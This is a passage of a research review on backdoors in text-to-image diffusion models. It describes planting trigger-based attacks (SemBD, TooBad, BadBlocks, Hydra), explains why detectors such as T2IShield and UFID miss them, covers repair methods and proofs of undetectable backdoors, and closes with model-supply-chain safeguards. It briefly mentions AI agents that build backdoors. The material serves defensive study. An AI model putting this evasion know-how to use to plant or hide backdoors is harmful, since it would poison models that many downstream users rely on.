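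The trigger phrase would also be hard to recognise. If "beautiful dog" produces zebras, or the target is only a small patch, the rest of the picture can still vary, which also weakens UFID. Ordinary words make images alike too, since every prompt containing "dog" should produce a dog. Consistent results from one word are therefore less suspicious than consistent results from one noise pattern, because random noise should not favour any particular picture.

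### Repairing a model after a suspicious prompt

Defences against prompt triggers are therefore usually applied only after a check on individual prompts has flagged one as suspicious. T2IShield then looks for the trigger within the flagged prompt and edits the model to break the link between the trigger and the target, roughly the reverse of what EvilEdit does. This requires access to the model's weights and depends on identifying the trigger correctly.

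*Backdoor Sentinel*, from February 2026, tests two editing methods that can remove a backdoor. UCE changes the cross-attention layers, and REFACT changes the text encoder. With UCE, the defender might make "beautiful dog" mean the same as an empty prompt. That stops the zebras, but it also erases the phrase's meaning, leaving the model with nothing to draw in their place.

Backdoor Sentinel's repair method does not need to identify the trigger. Its detector compares the noise predictions from neighbouring denoising steps and flags a prompt if they differ unusually at any step. The detector was 74% to 96% accurate across five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4. An outside auditor can run this check on records of the noise predictions, without seeing the weights, but it can detect a backdoor only after somebody enters the trigger.

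For the repair, a language model expands one flagged prompt into 100 longer ones that all contain the original wording. The suspect model and a clean reference model each draw a picture for every prompt. Further training then minimises:

‖ε_θ(x_ref,t, t, prompt) − ε‖² + w · cos(ε_θ(x_ref,t, t, prompt), ε_θ(x_bad,t, t, prompt))

Here x_ref,t and x_bad,t are noisy versions of the reference model's picture and the suspect model's picture. The first term trains the model to restore the clean picture even though the prompt contains the trigger. The second term makes the model's predictions for the two pictures less alike, which disrupts the path towards the target. Training with the first term alone left an average ASR of 39%.

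The training covers only the part of the denoising process where the detector found unusual changes, which was the first 20% for BadT2I and the first 60% for EvilEdit and a DreamBooth backdoor. Training on every step took about four times as long to reach a similar attack success rate against BadT2I with a sentence trigger, and it did more damage to ordinary images.

The next table shows the results on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each cell gives the remaining ASR, then the FID on ordinary prompts. This FID compares the model's images with a clean model's images, not with real photographs.

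| Attack | Before repair | UCE | REFACT | Backdoor Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, invisible character | 100%; 39.3 | 0.8%; 128.5 | 0.5%; 39.4 | 0%; 43.5 |
| BadT2I, sentence | 100%; 41.2 | 0.1%; 46.7 | 74.5%; 41.2 | 0%; 46.6 |
| EvilEdit | 46.8%; 36.3 | 0.6%; 112.4 | 37.3%; 36.8 | 4.0%; 44.4 |
| DreamBooth | 92.9%; 54.8 | 91.4%; 73.3 | 81.7%; 54.8 | 2.0%; 35.1 |

UCE removed three of the four backdoors but badly damaged ordinary images in two of those cases. REFACT did little damage but removed only the backdoor with a single-character trigger. *Backdoor Sentinel* was the only method to deal with all four.

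Its average FID fell slightly, from 42.9 to 42.4, but only because the repair undid much of the harm the DreamBooth backdoor had done to the model. The repair worsened FID by 4 to 8 points for three of the attacks.

After the repair, Stable Diffusion XL had an ASR of 0% to 5.5%, and its FID rose by at most 6.4 points. Both models use a U-Net. The detector also worked on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a diffusion transformer, with 77% to 85% accuracy against BadT2I. However, the repair results do not extend to that design.

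### What each method requires

All the methods that repair a model need access to its weights. The table leaves out T2IShield, which also needs a flagged prompt.

| Method | Triggers covered | Other requirements | Reported computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elijah | Noise | Clean models for setting the alarm level; real or generated images for the repair | None given |
| TERD | Noise | Weights; clean models, with or without backdoored examples | 11 to 24 minutes on an A100 |
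| PureDiffusion | Noise | Weights; several clean models for one of its checks | About 40 seconds on an RTX 4090 |
| Diff-Cleanse | Noise | Generated images for the repair | About a minute for pruning, plus the search and fine-tuning |
| Backdoor Sentinel | Prompt | 500 ordinary prompts, a flagged prompt and a clean reference model | About 3 minutes on an A100 for the repair |

None of these methods covers both kinds of trigger. A company checking a text-to-image checkpoint before using it could search for a noise trigger, but would have no comparable search for a hidden phrase.

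Someone with a clean reference model could often use that model instead of repairing the suspect one. *Backdoor Sentinel* is more useful to a company that has fine-tuned the suspect model to do things the reference can't. The reference can be an older or smaller model, as it was in the Stable Diffusion XL tests, and it only has to respond normally to the flagged prompt. The repair trains on variations of that one prompt, so a second backdoor with an unrelated trigger could easily survive it.

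## Where current defences fail

Most detection and repair results so far come from the teams that designed the defences. These teams have a strong incentive to tune their own methods carefully, and they can test only against attacks that already exist. Defences have often done much worse when other people ran them or when researchers designed new attacks to evade them.

### Independent tests

Lin and colleagues tested four defences against the attacks in their benchmark. One of them, TERD, has a check on individual noise inputs that correctly separated all the triggered noise from all the clean noise for BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion.

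Elijah's repair was less reliable. The target was a cartoon cat, so a successful repair should increase the error between the triggered images and the cat. For BadDiffusion, the error rose from 0.02 to 0.36, the same as when a fast sampler disables that attack. It rose from 0.03 to 0.16 for VillanDiffusion and only from 0.07 to 0.11 for TrojDiff. For InviBackdoor, an attack with a faint trigger, it stayed at about 0.095. The repair still improved that model's ordinary images, cutting FID from 58 to 19, so an owner who checked only image quality would have thought the repair had worked. An and colleagues had reported removing almost all of the first three backdoors. They used a different measure, but the small change for TrojDiff is hard to reconcile with their result.

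Lin and colleagues tested the defence against prompt triggers that Chew's group published before PEPPER. It makes small changes to each prompt, and they used the version that replaces words with synonyms.

| Attack (dog to cat) | ASR before | ASR with synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 96.8% | 100% |
| BadT2I | 40.3% | 83.3% |
| Textual Inversion | 88.7% | 40.0% |
| EvilEdit | 61.1% | 45.0% |

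BadT2I's success rate doubled when the defence replaced words with synonyms. Its trigger is an invisible character, which synonym replacement leaves in place, and replacing the word "dog" may have made the model less likely to draw a dog. The test is a little unfair to the defence because it leaves out three other versions. One of them changes lookalike foreign letters back into Latin ones and would probably have removed the Rickrolling trigger.

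T2IShield's repair cut the success rate of all five object-swapping attacks to zero. But the models' accuracy on ordinary prompts also fell to zero in every case, which would mean they no longer drew anything the user asked for. Lin and colleagues do not explain this. A fault in the test seems as likely as a complete failure of the repair, so these figures are weak evidence of whether the repair works.

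### When attention looks normal

T2IShield's detector relies on a trigger making the attention maps of different words look alike. Lin and colleagues plotted the maps for several attacks. The effect was clear for a VillanDiffusion backdoor that always produces the same image, but absent for EvilEdit, where each word still had a distinct map.

The likely reason is that a fixed image has to override the whole prompt, whereas an object swap changes only one word. If "a dog on a beach" produces a cat on a beach, the map for "beach" need not change. Lin and colleagues suggest a finer check for mismatches, such as the map for "dog" lying over a cat.

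Their evidence is a set of example pictures, but detection rates from other teams mostly agree with it. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that T2IShield's two tests detected EvilEdit with accuracies of 54% and 55.5%, little better than guessing. The SET paper reported a similar result, and only the NDDL paper found that T2IShield worked well.

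### Faint triggers in the noise

In *TooBad*, Truong and Le (2026) defeated Elijah, TERD and their own defence from a year earlier, PureDiffusion. All three defences search a model's weights for a trigger. The next table shows the share of backdoored models each one caught. Most of the experiments used small CIFAR-10 models.

| Defence | VillanDiffusion | TooBad |
|---|---|---|
| Elijah | 14.8% | 0% |
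| TERD | 86.2% | 0% |
| PureDiffusion | 100% | 0% |

These defences depend on a trigger shifting the noise strongly enough for a search to recover it. TooBad's trigger is so faint that triggered noise closely resembles ordinary noise, and the searches returned patterns far from the real trigger. When Truong and Le removed the limit on the trigger's strength, PureDiffusion again caught every model and TERD caught 77%, which supports this explanation. All three defences also missed UIBDiffusion, an earlier attack with a faint trigger.

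The paper also reports 0% overall accuracy for the defences against TooBad. This is odd, because a defence that called every model clean would still be right about the clean ones. The missed backdoors are therefore better evidence of the defences' failure than the accuracy figures.

TooBad also needs far fewer poisoned examples than older attacks. At a poison rate of 1%, it succeeded 93% of the time, while VillanDiffusion failed completely. Truong and Le argue that this turns a theoretical risk into a realistic one. But the attacker still has to change how the model trains, so an outsider who can only add a few images to the training data could not use the method. Someone also has to add the trigger to the starting noise.

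### Triggers made of meaning

Most prompt attacks use a particular character, word or phrase as the trigger. Chen and colleagues presented SemBD, in which the trigger is a situation, such as a cat in a yard chasing a butterfly. Any sentence that describes the situation activates the backdoor, and the model may then draw an astronaut riding a horse on Mars. They had GPT-5 write 100 new descriptions of the situation, and all of them activated the backdoor in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

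The table shows the share of triggered prompts that each detector flagged when run on the same model. Another column gives each detector's false alarms on a clean model.

| Detector | Clean model | VillanDiffusion | EvilEdit | SemBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaviT2I | 9.8% | 99.0% | 22.2% | 12.0% |
| UFID | 18.7% | 85.8% | 37.0% | 20.1% |
| T2IShield, simpler test | 11.4% | 96.7% | 35.2% | 25.8% |
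| T2IShield, finer test | 5.4% | 68.5% | 10.8% | 2.0% |

The clean column matters because a detector that flags prompts at random still catches some triggers. NaviT2I and UFID flagged SemBD's prompts barely more often than prompts for a model with no backdoor. On a half-clean, half-triggered test set, the four detectors' accuracy ranged from 39.5% to 57.0%.

NaviT2I failed against SemBD because it looks for one word with too much influence, and SemBD has no such word. T2IShield's two tests caught 98% to 100% of triggered prompts when the target was a single object, but few when the target was a scene with several objects, because no one object then dominated the attention maps.

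Rewriting prompts may not help much either, because PEPPER is designed to change a prompt's words while keeping the picture they describe, and SemBD uses that picture as its trigger. Nobody has reported testing PEPPER against SemBD.

SemBD has a weakness that defenders could use, which is that it sometimes activates when part of the situation is missing. On Stable Diffusion XL, prompts that left out the cat activated it 38% of the time, and prompts that left out the yard did so 30% of the time. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the rates were 7% and 18%. Someone writing about butterflies in gardens might therefore discover the backdoor by accident.

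### Changes in a small part of the network

In *BadBlocks*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) put a backdoor into only a small part of Stable Diffusion 1.5's denoiser, changing 18 million of the model's roughly 1,066 million parameters. With five triggers, T2IShield's simpler test caught 94% to 97% of triggered prompts for the ordinary Rickrolling attack. It caught only 9% to 11% when the backdoor was confined to that part of the denoiser, and the attack still succeeded about 98% of the time.

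T2IShield's test failed because it averages the attention maps from the whole network. In the example of "cow" and "buffalo", a trigger cut its measure F from 0.42 to 0.07 by making the two words' maps similar. If the model had ten attention layers and the trigger changed only one of them, the averaged maps would be (0.775, 0.225) and (0.225, 0.775), and F would fall only to 0.39. A threshold low enough to let ordinary prompts through would probably miss that drop, but checking each layer separately might catch it.

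*BadBlocks* says the attack gets past the best available defences, which is more than its evidence supports. It reports detection scores for only the simpler of T2IShield's two tests. Methods that do not average attention, such as UFID, might have done better.

The attack also needed only 5.6 GB of graphics memory, compared with 18.5 GB for BadT2I, and Wu and colleagues ran it on ordinary gaming cards.

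### Many backdoors in one model

People often fine-tune a shared checkpoint and publish the result, which others then fine-tune again, so several attackers could each add backdoors to the same model. *Awakening the Hydra* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated eight attackers who added a total of 500 backdoors to one model. Each backdoor combined a trigger with a particular object, so one trigger might turn sunglasses into a sandwich and do nothing to other objects.

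Older attacks performed poorly with such numbers. EvilEdit's success rate fell to between 19% and 26%, depending on whether a program or a person judged the pictures, and the model's FID rose to 81, damage that anyone who tried the model would have noticed. Hydra, the group's own method, succeeded at least 95% of the time with an FID of 20.1, compared with 18.7 for a clean model.

Two detectors did poorly against Hydra. The table gives their F1 scores for three sources of prompts.

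| Detector | LAION | COCO | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, simpler test | 8.2% | 9.3% | 15.5% |
| T2IShield, finer test | 16.6% | 21.9% | 32.1% |
| Dynamic Attention Analysis, better version | 30.8% | 31.5% | 66.2% |

If half the prompts contained triggers, a detector that flagged every prompt would score 67%, so even the best of these results is poor. Wang and colleagues do not explain why the detectors failed or name the model they used for these scores, though most of their tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5. The detectors probably failed because, as with EvilEdit, each trigger redirects one object and leaves the other words' attention unchanged.

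Hundreds of backdoors are also a problem for repairs that work from one suspicious prompt, such as Backdoor Sentinel's. Later attacks do not reliably overwrite earlier ones. Hydra's attack still succeeded 89% of the time after five other methods had each added backdoors to the same model.

### What the tests leave out

Most tests of prompt defences use Stable Diffusion 1.5, and most tests of noise defences use small CIFAR-10 models. Results depend heavily on the model. When Lin and colleagues repeated their attacks on Stable Diffusion 2.0, the success rate for swapping a dog for a cat fell from 40.3% to 8.3% with BadT2I and from 51.3% to 4.4% with DreamBooth. A detector's score on the older version may be a poor guide to its performance on the newer one, even though the two are closely related. Diffusion transformers differ more, and NDDL made several times as many mistakes on them. Attacks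 already work on this design, with Hydra succeeding about 95% of the time on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

These tests also mostly use attacks that the defenders already knew about. The results for SemBD, BadBlocks and Hydra show how quickly a good score can become outdated. None of the papers on these attacks tested SET, NDDL or PEPPER, so they do not show how well the newest defences would work. Attack researchers also choose which defences to test, and they have as much interest in favourable results as defence researchers do.

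Different papers can report very different results for the same detector and attack. Chen and colleagues measured NaviT2I's accuracy against EvilEdit at 54.3%, which is lower than the SET paper's figure and about 40 percentage points below the NDDL paper's. Results can also vary with the random seed. When they repeated SemBD with six seeds, T2IShield's simpler test flagged from 12% to 36% of triggered prompts.

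Many of the test sets are half clean and half triggered. Lin and colleagues' benchmark, for example, tested T2IShield on 500 prompts of each kind. Such a set can show that a detector tells the two apart, but in a service where triggers are rare, most of its alarms would still be false.

Wu and colleagues list adapters among the areas that defence research has barely explored, together with ControlNet, an add-on that lets users guide a picture with a sketch or a pose. NDDL does include MasqLoRA in its tests, but many people attach several adapters at once, and checking each adapter alone would miss a backdoor that worked only in combination. Checking every combination would soon become impractical, since a studio with 20 adapters has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three.

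### Backdoors that are provably hard to detect

Better detectors may close some of these gaps, but cryptography limits what they can be guaranteed to catch. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest company hired to train a classifier can plant a backdoor that is impossible to detect in any practical amount of computing time, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as experts believe.

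Their first method works with any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The altered classifier checks whether part of the input is a valid signature. If so, it gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it gives the normal one. A tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to find any input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The guarantee does not cover someone who can read the network, because the part that checks signatures might be visible.

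The second method withstands white-box access, but the proof covers only simple types of model, such as a network with one hidden layer of random weights. Training such a model starts with drawing a large set of random numbers. The dishonest company draws them from a distribution with a secret pattern, then trains the model normally. Without the secret, finding the pattern is as hard as solving problems that have no known efficient solution. Even a customer with the full model and all the training data could do barely better than guess whether the pattern was there.

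Neither proof covers a diffusion model. The signature method does not require the output to be a label, so the same idea should apply to an image generator that a tester can use but not inspect. The white-box result is much harder to extend, because a large generator's weights come from long training rather than one random draw.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) later extended the theory to deeper networks and to models that generate text. Its result for neural networks assumes that the company scrambles the network with a cryptographic technique before releasing it. Developers of image models normally publish plain weights, so the result does not apply to the checkpoints people download today.

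The proofs rule out a practical test that is certain to find every possible backdoor in every kind of model. They do not imply that SemBD or TooBad is undetectable. Three defences missed every TooBad model, but another defence might find them all.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) argues that a defender may not need to detect a backdoor to remove it. The paper proves that a user can sometimes get correct answers from a backdoored model without learning whether it has a backdoor.

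The simplest case is a model of a linear function. Suppose the correct rule is to double the input, and the user wants the answer for 5, which is the attacker's trigger. The user picks a random number, such as 8, and asks the model about 13 (5 + 8) and 8. The answers are 26 and 16, and the difference is 10, which is the correct answer for 5. The model never receives the trigger. It may be wrong about some other inputs, so the user repeats this with new random numbers and combines the results.

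This works because the correct answers follow a known kind of rule. The proofs cover rules that are close to linear or polynomial, and some others with a similarly simple structure. The correct picture for "a dog on a beach" follows no such rule, and nobody can subtract one picture from another to get it. The reply therefore shows that some undetectable backdoors can be removed, but it gives image services no method they could use now.

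Users can treat every downloaded model as suspect and alter it in a way that might disable a backdoor. Ordinary fine-tuning is the easiest way to do this, but the evidence that it works is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that the Hydra backdoor's success rate fell steadily with further fine-tuning, while accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed fairly stable. The decline was smaller when users trained a LoRA adapter instead of the whole model. Another backdoor, SemBD, still succeeded more than 90% of the time after either kind of fine-tuning.

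Pruning did remove SemBD, but at a high cost:

| Share pruned | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 23.8 |
| 30% | 97% | 27.3 |
| 40% | 63% | 29.5 |
| 50% | 0% | 47.5 |

Simple pruning had doubled FID by the time the backdoor stopped working. It did not target the parts of the network that respond to the trigger, so a more selective method might do less damage.

### What a convincing test would include

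A convincing test would start with attacks the defence's designers had not seen. Some should come from a separate team that knows exactly how the defence works and tries to defeat it, since a real attacker can read the papers that describe it. The designers should fix every threshold before the test, because SET's results show that a score can depend heavily on how settings are chosen, and a real defender would have no triggered prompts for tuning them.

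Tests of defences should cover current diffusion transformers as well as Stable Diffusion 1.5. The clean models should include fine-tuned copies, personalised models and adapters with advertised trigger words. Like backdoored models, these differ from the base model and respond strongly to particular words, so a defence developed with only base models as clean examples might flag them all. Some tests should combine several adapters, only one of which has a backdoor.

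People testing a detector should count a prompt containing a trigger only if they have first confirmed that the trigger produces the target with that prompt. They also need far more ordinary prompts than most studies use. Showing that the false-alarm rate is probably below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 ordinary prompts with no false alarms.

To test a repair, testers should measure how often the original trigger still works, then search for other triggers that produce the same target. They should also plant a second, unrelated backdoor to see whether it survives the repair, and fine-tune the repaired model to see whether the original backdoor returns. They should check ordinary images both on average and for prompts close to the target. People who designed neither the attacks nor the defence should repeat the whole test with several random seeds and publish the failures along with the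 average.

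## Safeguards for downloading and running models

No existing test can show that a downloaded image model is free of backdoors. Users can still block most of the attacks that criminals have carried out, such as malicious files and break-ins, and they can limit the harm if a model's weights contain a backdoor. Each safeguard deals with only some of these threats.

### File formats that store only numbers

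Hugging Face designed the safetensors format to replace pickle. A safetensors file has a header that describes the arrays of weights, followed by the weights themselves. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, the format has no executable content, so loading one cannot run an attacker's program, although the weights may still contain a backdoor.

The software that reads the format can also have faults. *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), an audit of the safetensors library by the security company Trail of Bits, found that the library did not properly check the header against the amount of data in the file. An attacker could append data to create a file that was valid in two formats. Two programs might then load different models from the same file, so a reviewer could approve one model while the company used the other.

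A rule about checkpoints also doesn't cover other types of file. *Comfy Org*, a list of published flaws in ComfyUI, includes one from July 2026 that involved a training dataset in pickle format and let an attacker run code without logging in. The flaw has a severity of 9.8 out of 10.

Some older models exist only as pickle files. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes a tool that lets such a file import only code on an approved list. This is safer than searching for known malware because it also blocks code nobody has yet identified as dangerous.

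### Scans by model hubs

Hugging Face scans every file for malware and starts a scan whenever someone uploads a change. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that a file without a result may still be waiting, or its scan may have failed. A file without a warning therefore hasn't necessarily passed.

Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes two checks. The first uses ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, to look for dangerous files, but it does not cover pickle exploits. The second lists the code a pickle file would import and highlights anything suspicious. The company warns that this is "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final judgement to the user. The page is partly out of date, since it still calls safetensors an experiment.

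Hugging Face also displays scan results from outside companies. Two of its pages, both titled *Third-party scanner*, describe these products. One covers Protect AI's scanner, which looks for exploits in pickle, Keras and other formats. The other covers JFrog's, which aims to reduce false alarms, because code inside a weights file is not always malicious. JFrog gives the example of a harmless test file, named to indicate that any detection would be a false positive, which other scanners on the site still marked unsafe. The example shows that false alarms happen but not how often, since JFrog chose it and sells a competing scanner.

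Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models and adapters, publishes similar results. Its *Model versions* shows that each file's record contains a pickle scan, a virus scan and several hashes. Arc en Ciel, a smaller site, has a stricter policy. According to its *Trust*, it normally delivers only files with a clean scan, and it withholds pickle files even if they pass.

ComfyUI's registry scans plug-ins, which contain code, but not model weights. Its *Standards* now includes the bans on risky plug-in code that the developers announced in January 2025. These rules make malicious plug-ins easier to spot but do not stop people from uploading them. ComfyUI's *Upscaler-4K Malicious Node Pack Post Mortem* describes two plug-in packs that appeared between 17 and 19 October 2025. A scanner flagged them on 21 October, and a reviewer confirmed the malware that evening. Users had already downloaded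 them 790 times.

### Fixed versions and file hashes

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. With a secure method such as SHA-256, changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. A company that saves the hash of an approved checkpoint can therefore detect if an attacker later replaces the file, whether on the hub or on the company's own server.

Requesting a fixed version of a repository gives similar protection. If a program always downloads the latest version, the owner can change the model after the company has tested it. Fixing the version should also protect against the timing flaw in Diffusers, because both requests would return the same files. The company then has to install security updates deliberately, because its software will no longer update automatically. ComfyUI makes it easier to fix plug-in versions, because it stores the version of each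 registry plug-in in the workflow.

A hash is useful only if it comes from somewhere the attacker doesn't control. Someone who replaces a checkpoint on a download page can replace the hash beside it too. If the publisher added the backdoor before release, the hash will still match.

Civitai lets anyone submit a file's hash to find out which model version it belongs to. A company that discovers old, unlabelled adapters on a server can look up as many as 10,000 in one request. A file with no match may have been altered, or it may come from another site or from a version that Civitai no longer publishes.

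### Signatures

A cryptographic signature links a hash to the signer's identity. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format and a command-line tool for signing models. The publisher's computer calculates a hash for every file in the model and signs the whole list with a private key. The user's computer checks the signature with the matching public key, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the list. The user also has to specify whose signature to expect, because an impostor can make a valid signature under another name.

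If the check succeeds, the user knows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. This protects users even if an attacker takes over the hub, because the attacker cannot sign as the original publisher without that publisher's key or login. Signature checking would also have exposed a fake OpenAI repository to anyone who required OpenAI's signature, provided OpenAI signed its releases.

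A signature does not prove that a model is free of backdoors. Suppose an attacker trains a backdoor into a checkpoint, publishes it as a model for studio lighting and signs it. Verification succeeds because the attacker did publish those files. It also succeeds if an honest hobbyist fine-tunes a backdoored base model and signs the result. Hugging Face lets users sign their uploads with a personal key, but warns that this guarantees a file's origin, not its safety.

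*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication. If the publisher signs only at publication, an insider could alter the weights beforehand, and the signature would cover the altered version.

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI. HiddenLayer, which helped develop the signing standard, says Google's Kaggle is adopting it too. Signatures will probably help least with adapters, because many come from hobbyists under pseudonyms. A signature can show that two adapters came from the same person, but it gives a stranger little reason to trust that person.

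### Records of training data and parent models

A publisher can also sign statements about how a model was made. CoSAI distinguishes claims about provenance, such as which data and process produced the model, from claims about properties, such as a test score. A company with records that link each model to its parents could quickly find every descendant of a base model that turned out to have a backdoor.

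Such records are reliable only if their authors are honest. CoSAI says users should stop trusting anyone who signs a false claim, but they can do so only after someone discovers that it is false. Even when a record accurately names a collection of a billion web images, readers can't tell from it whether some of those images are poisoned.

Existing records are also often too vague to trace a backdoor. Civitai's record for one popular checkpoint lists its base model as "Illustrious", which is the name of a model family, and doesn't identify the exact parent file. Safetensors headers can contain more detail, and Civitai's *ModelParseMetadata* describes a tool that reads them, but anyone who republishes an unsigned file can rewrite its header. In September 2025, CoSAI still described signed provenance as a future addition to the OMS tool.

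### Isolated servers

ComfyUI is designed to run on the user's own computer. By default it accepts connections only from the same machine, and its *Security Policy* treats anyone who can reach its web address as trusted. A user who opens it to the internet is responsible for protecting it. Attacks on exposed servers in 2026 indicate that many users who do this add no protection.

Snyk's *Hacking ComfyUI Through Custom Nodes* reports that members of the ComfyUI community recommend a reverse proxy, a gateway that requires a login before passing requests on. The operator also has to keep the software up to date. For example, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2422* (2026) strongly recommends version 3.38 or later of the plug-in manager because of a flaw in earlier versions.

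A login keeps strangers out but does not stop a malicious plug-in that the operator has installed. ComfyUI's *Install custom node* advises people to choose trusted authors and avoid obscure plug-ins. To limit the damage a malicious plug-in could do, the operator can also run the generator on a machine without access to passwords, customer files or other company systems, and block its outgoing connections once the downloads have finished.

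Running a model on an isolated server does not change the images it generates. If the model adds a hidden mark to 1,000 training images, the mark will still be in those images when they leave the server.

### Tests of behaviour and checks on outputs

Running a model on many ordinary prompts before release can reveal backdoors that activate often. If a tester runs 3,000 typical prompts and finds nothing wrong, any backdoor probably affects fewer than one typical prompt in 1,000, assuming the tester would recognise its effect. This offers reassurance about accidental activation, but little about deliberate activation by an attacker who knows the trigger.

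An adapter is easier to test than a checkpoint because the tester can detach it and compare the pictures made with and without it. If the prompt and starting noise are the same, the pictures should differ in the advertised way. A lighting adapter that turns a car into a cat is suspect. The tester should also try adapters in the combinations people will use.

Checks on finished images can catch a harmful target even if nobody knows the trigger. In *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025), Civitai describes scanning both prompts and generated images. Its system checks for prohibited content and the likenesses of real people, so it might stop a backdoor that produces violent pictures. Those checks would not cover a backdoor that replaced a company's product with a competitor's. The system also does not protect people who download an adapter from Civitai and use it on their own computers.

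A service could check each picture against its prompt. This would probably detect a cat in place of a dog, but could miss a small logo in the corner.

### Whether hubs audit adapters for backdoors

Lyu and colleagues wrote that the main model-sharing communities "generally lack" backdoor audits for LoRA adapters. They cited no survey, but the hubs' own documentation from 2026 supports them:

| Platform | Checks described in its documentation | Test for hidden triggers |
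|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Malware, pickle imports, leaked passwords and keys, outside scanners | None described |
| Civitai | Malware, pickle contents, file hashes; prohibited content in prompts and images | None described |
| ComfyUI registry | Plug-in code | None described; the registry does not check model weights |

Hubs may test adapters for backdoors without documenting it. They have good reason to keep some methods secret, and ComfyUI says it does so with its plug-in scanner. But a hub that ran such tests would probably tell users which adapters had passed, as Civitai does with virus scans. The claim that these platforms don't test for backdoors is therefore well supported.

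Lyu and colleagues suggest a lightweight audit called "systematic semantic probing". It measures how similar two phrases, such as "car" and "cool car", are in the model's internal representations, with and without the adapter. Suppose their similarity is 0.90 in the base model. An ordinary car adapter might reduce it to 0.87, whereas a backdoored one might reduce it to 0.30 because it makes "cool car" mean "cat". In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the similarity fell sharply with the backdoored adapter, in both the text encoder and the U-Net, but stayed close to the base model's with a clean one.

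Comparing phrases in the text encoder requires no images, so an auditor could check thousands of them quickly. Putting each of 1,000 common adjectives before "car" gives 1,000 phrases to test, but using two different adjectives gives almost a million. A trigger that depends on the meaning of a whole sentence could escape any list of such phrases.

The evidence for this audit is also narrow. MasqLoRA deliberately moves the trigger's embedding towards the target's, which is the change the audit is designed to detect, and Lyu and colleagues do not report how many clean adapters would be flagged. An adapter with an advertised trigger word is supposed to change that word's meaning. Civitai's records have a field for such words, so an auditor could exclude them and investigate only undisclosed changes. A hub could reasonably use the results to choose adapters for closer inspection, but not to remove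 them automatically.

### A worked example

Suppose a company that makes parcel-sorting cameras wants to train a classifier to recognise ten kinds of damage. It has few real photographs, so it downloads a base model from a well-known developer and two adapters from hobbyists, one for crushed cardboard and one for warehouse lighting. It plans to generate 1,000 pictures of each kind of damage from 500 text prompts.

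The table lists the checks in order. The costs are rough estimates that assume each image takes five seconds on a graphics processor rented for $2 an hour.

| Check | Cost | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record each publisher, exact version, parent model and stated training data | Two hours | The publishers' statements may be false |
| 2. Accept only safetensors files, and no custom code | Nothing, if the files exist in that format | A backdoor in the weights |
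| 3. Verify the base model's signature or official hash, and save the hashes of all three files | Half an hour | The publishers themselves may have added a backdoor |
| 4. Review the hub's scan results and set up an isolated server with a login | Half a day | New malware may pass the scan, though it could reach little |
| 5. Run all 500 prompts on the base model alone, with each adapter and with both | About $6 for 2,000 images, plus two hours to view them | Subtle changes, or a backdoor that activates only sometimes |
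| 6. Inspect 100 random pictures of each kind of damage from the finished set | One hour | Marks too faint to see |
| 7. Train a second classifier without these generated pictures, and compare the two on real photographs | One more training run | A backdoor that responds only to the attacker's mark |

The early checks take little effort and could rule out a model or adapter before the company has run anything. For instance, if an adapter is available only as a pickle file from an unknown account, the simplest decision is to find a different one.

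Unlike a public image service, the company writes every prompt itself. A trigger phrase that appears in none of the 500 prompts will never activate the backdoor, so the company doesn't need to search for it. If a prompt does contain one, the fifth check may well reveal it. The company should save the approved list and repeat the test whenever someone adds a prompt.

A mark that appears in pictures from ordinary prompts is a bigger danger. Suppose a visible magenta square appeared in 27 of the 1,000 pictures of crushed corners, about the same share as in the most effective TEMPO-Diffusion test. A random sample of 100 pictures would have about a 94% chance of including at least one with the square. But a reviewer could not see the faint stripes that Lu and colleagues used, even if every picture contained them.

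The second classifier would not reliably expose such stripes either. Both classifiers could perform equally well on real photographs, because the attacker has not yet put the mark on any parcels. The company could reduce the risk by producing half the pictures with an unrelated generator. This would dilute the mark, much as marking only half of the chosen class did in Lu and colleagues' tests, but it might not remove the backdoor.

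Most of the remaining doubt concerns the adapters, since the base model comes from a known developer. If the company can photograph a few dozen damaged parcels, it could train its own adapters and avoid the hobbyists' files. That might take a day or two, which would probably be worthwhile for a classifier that controlled a vehicle. A parcel company might reasonably accept the risk, because a misread parcel costs little and an attacker would have to put the mark in front of the camera.

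### The case for stronger safeguards

A backdoor takes few resources to make, as EvilEdit and the AI agents of Dabholkar and colleagues demonstrated, and one file can reach many people. Lyu and colleagues describe individual adapters with hundreds of thousands or millions of downloads, and one version of the Illustrious-based checkpoint in Civitai's documentation had more than 215,000.

Individual users cannot easily protect themselves, because the best detectors require technical skill and still miss some attacks. A hub can check each model once for everybody. If a basic behavioural audit cost $5, auditing an adapter with 100,000 downloads would cost 0.005 cents per download.

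*Position*, a paper on the supply chain for machine-learning models, argues that the open system for sharing models has significant risks, some of which attackers have already exploited. Its examples include malicious replacements for models and training on poisoned data. Basic measures such as signatures and better records would help against several of these problems, so the case for them holds even if learned backdoors are rare.

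### The case for restraint

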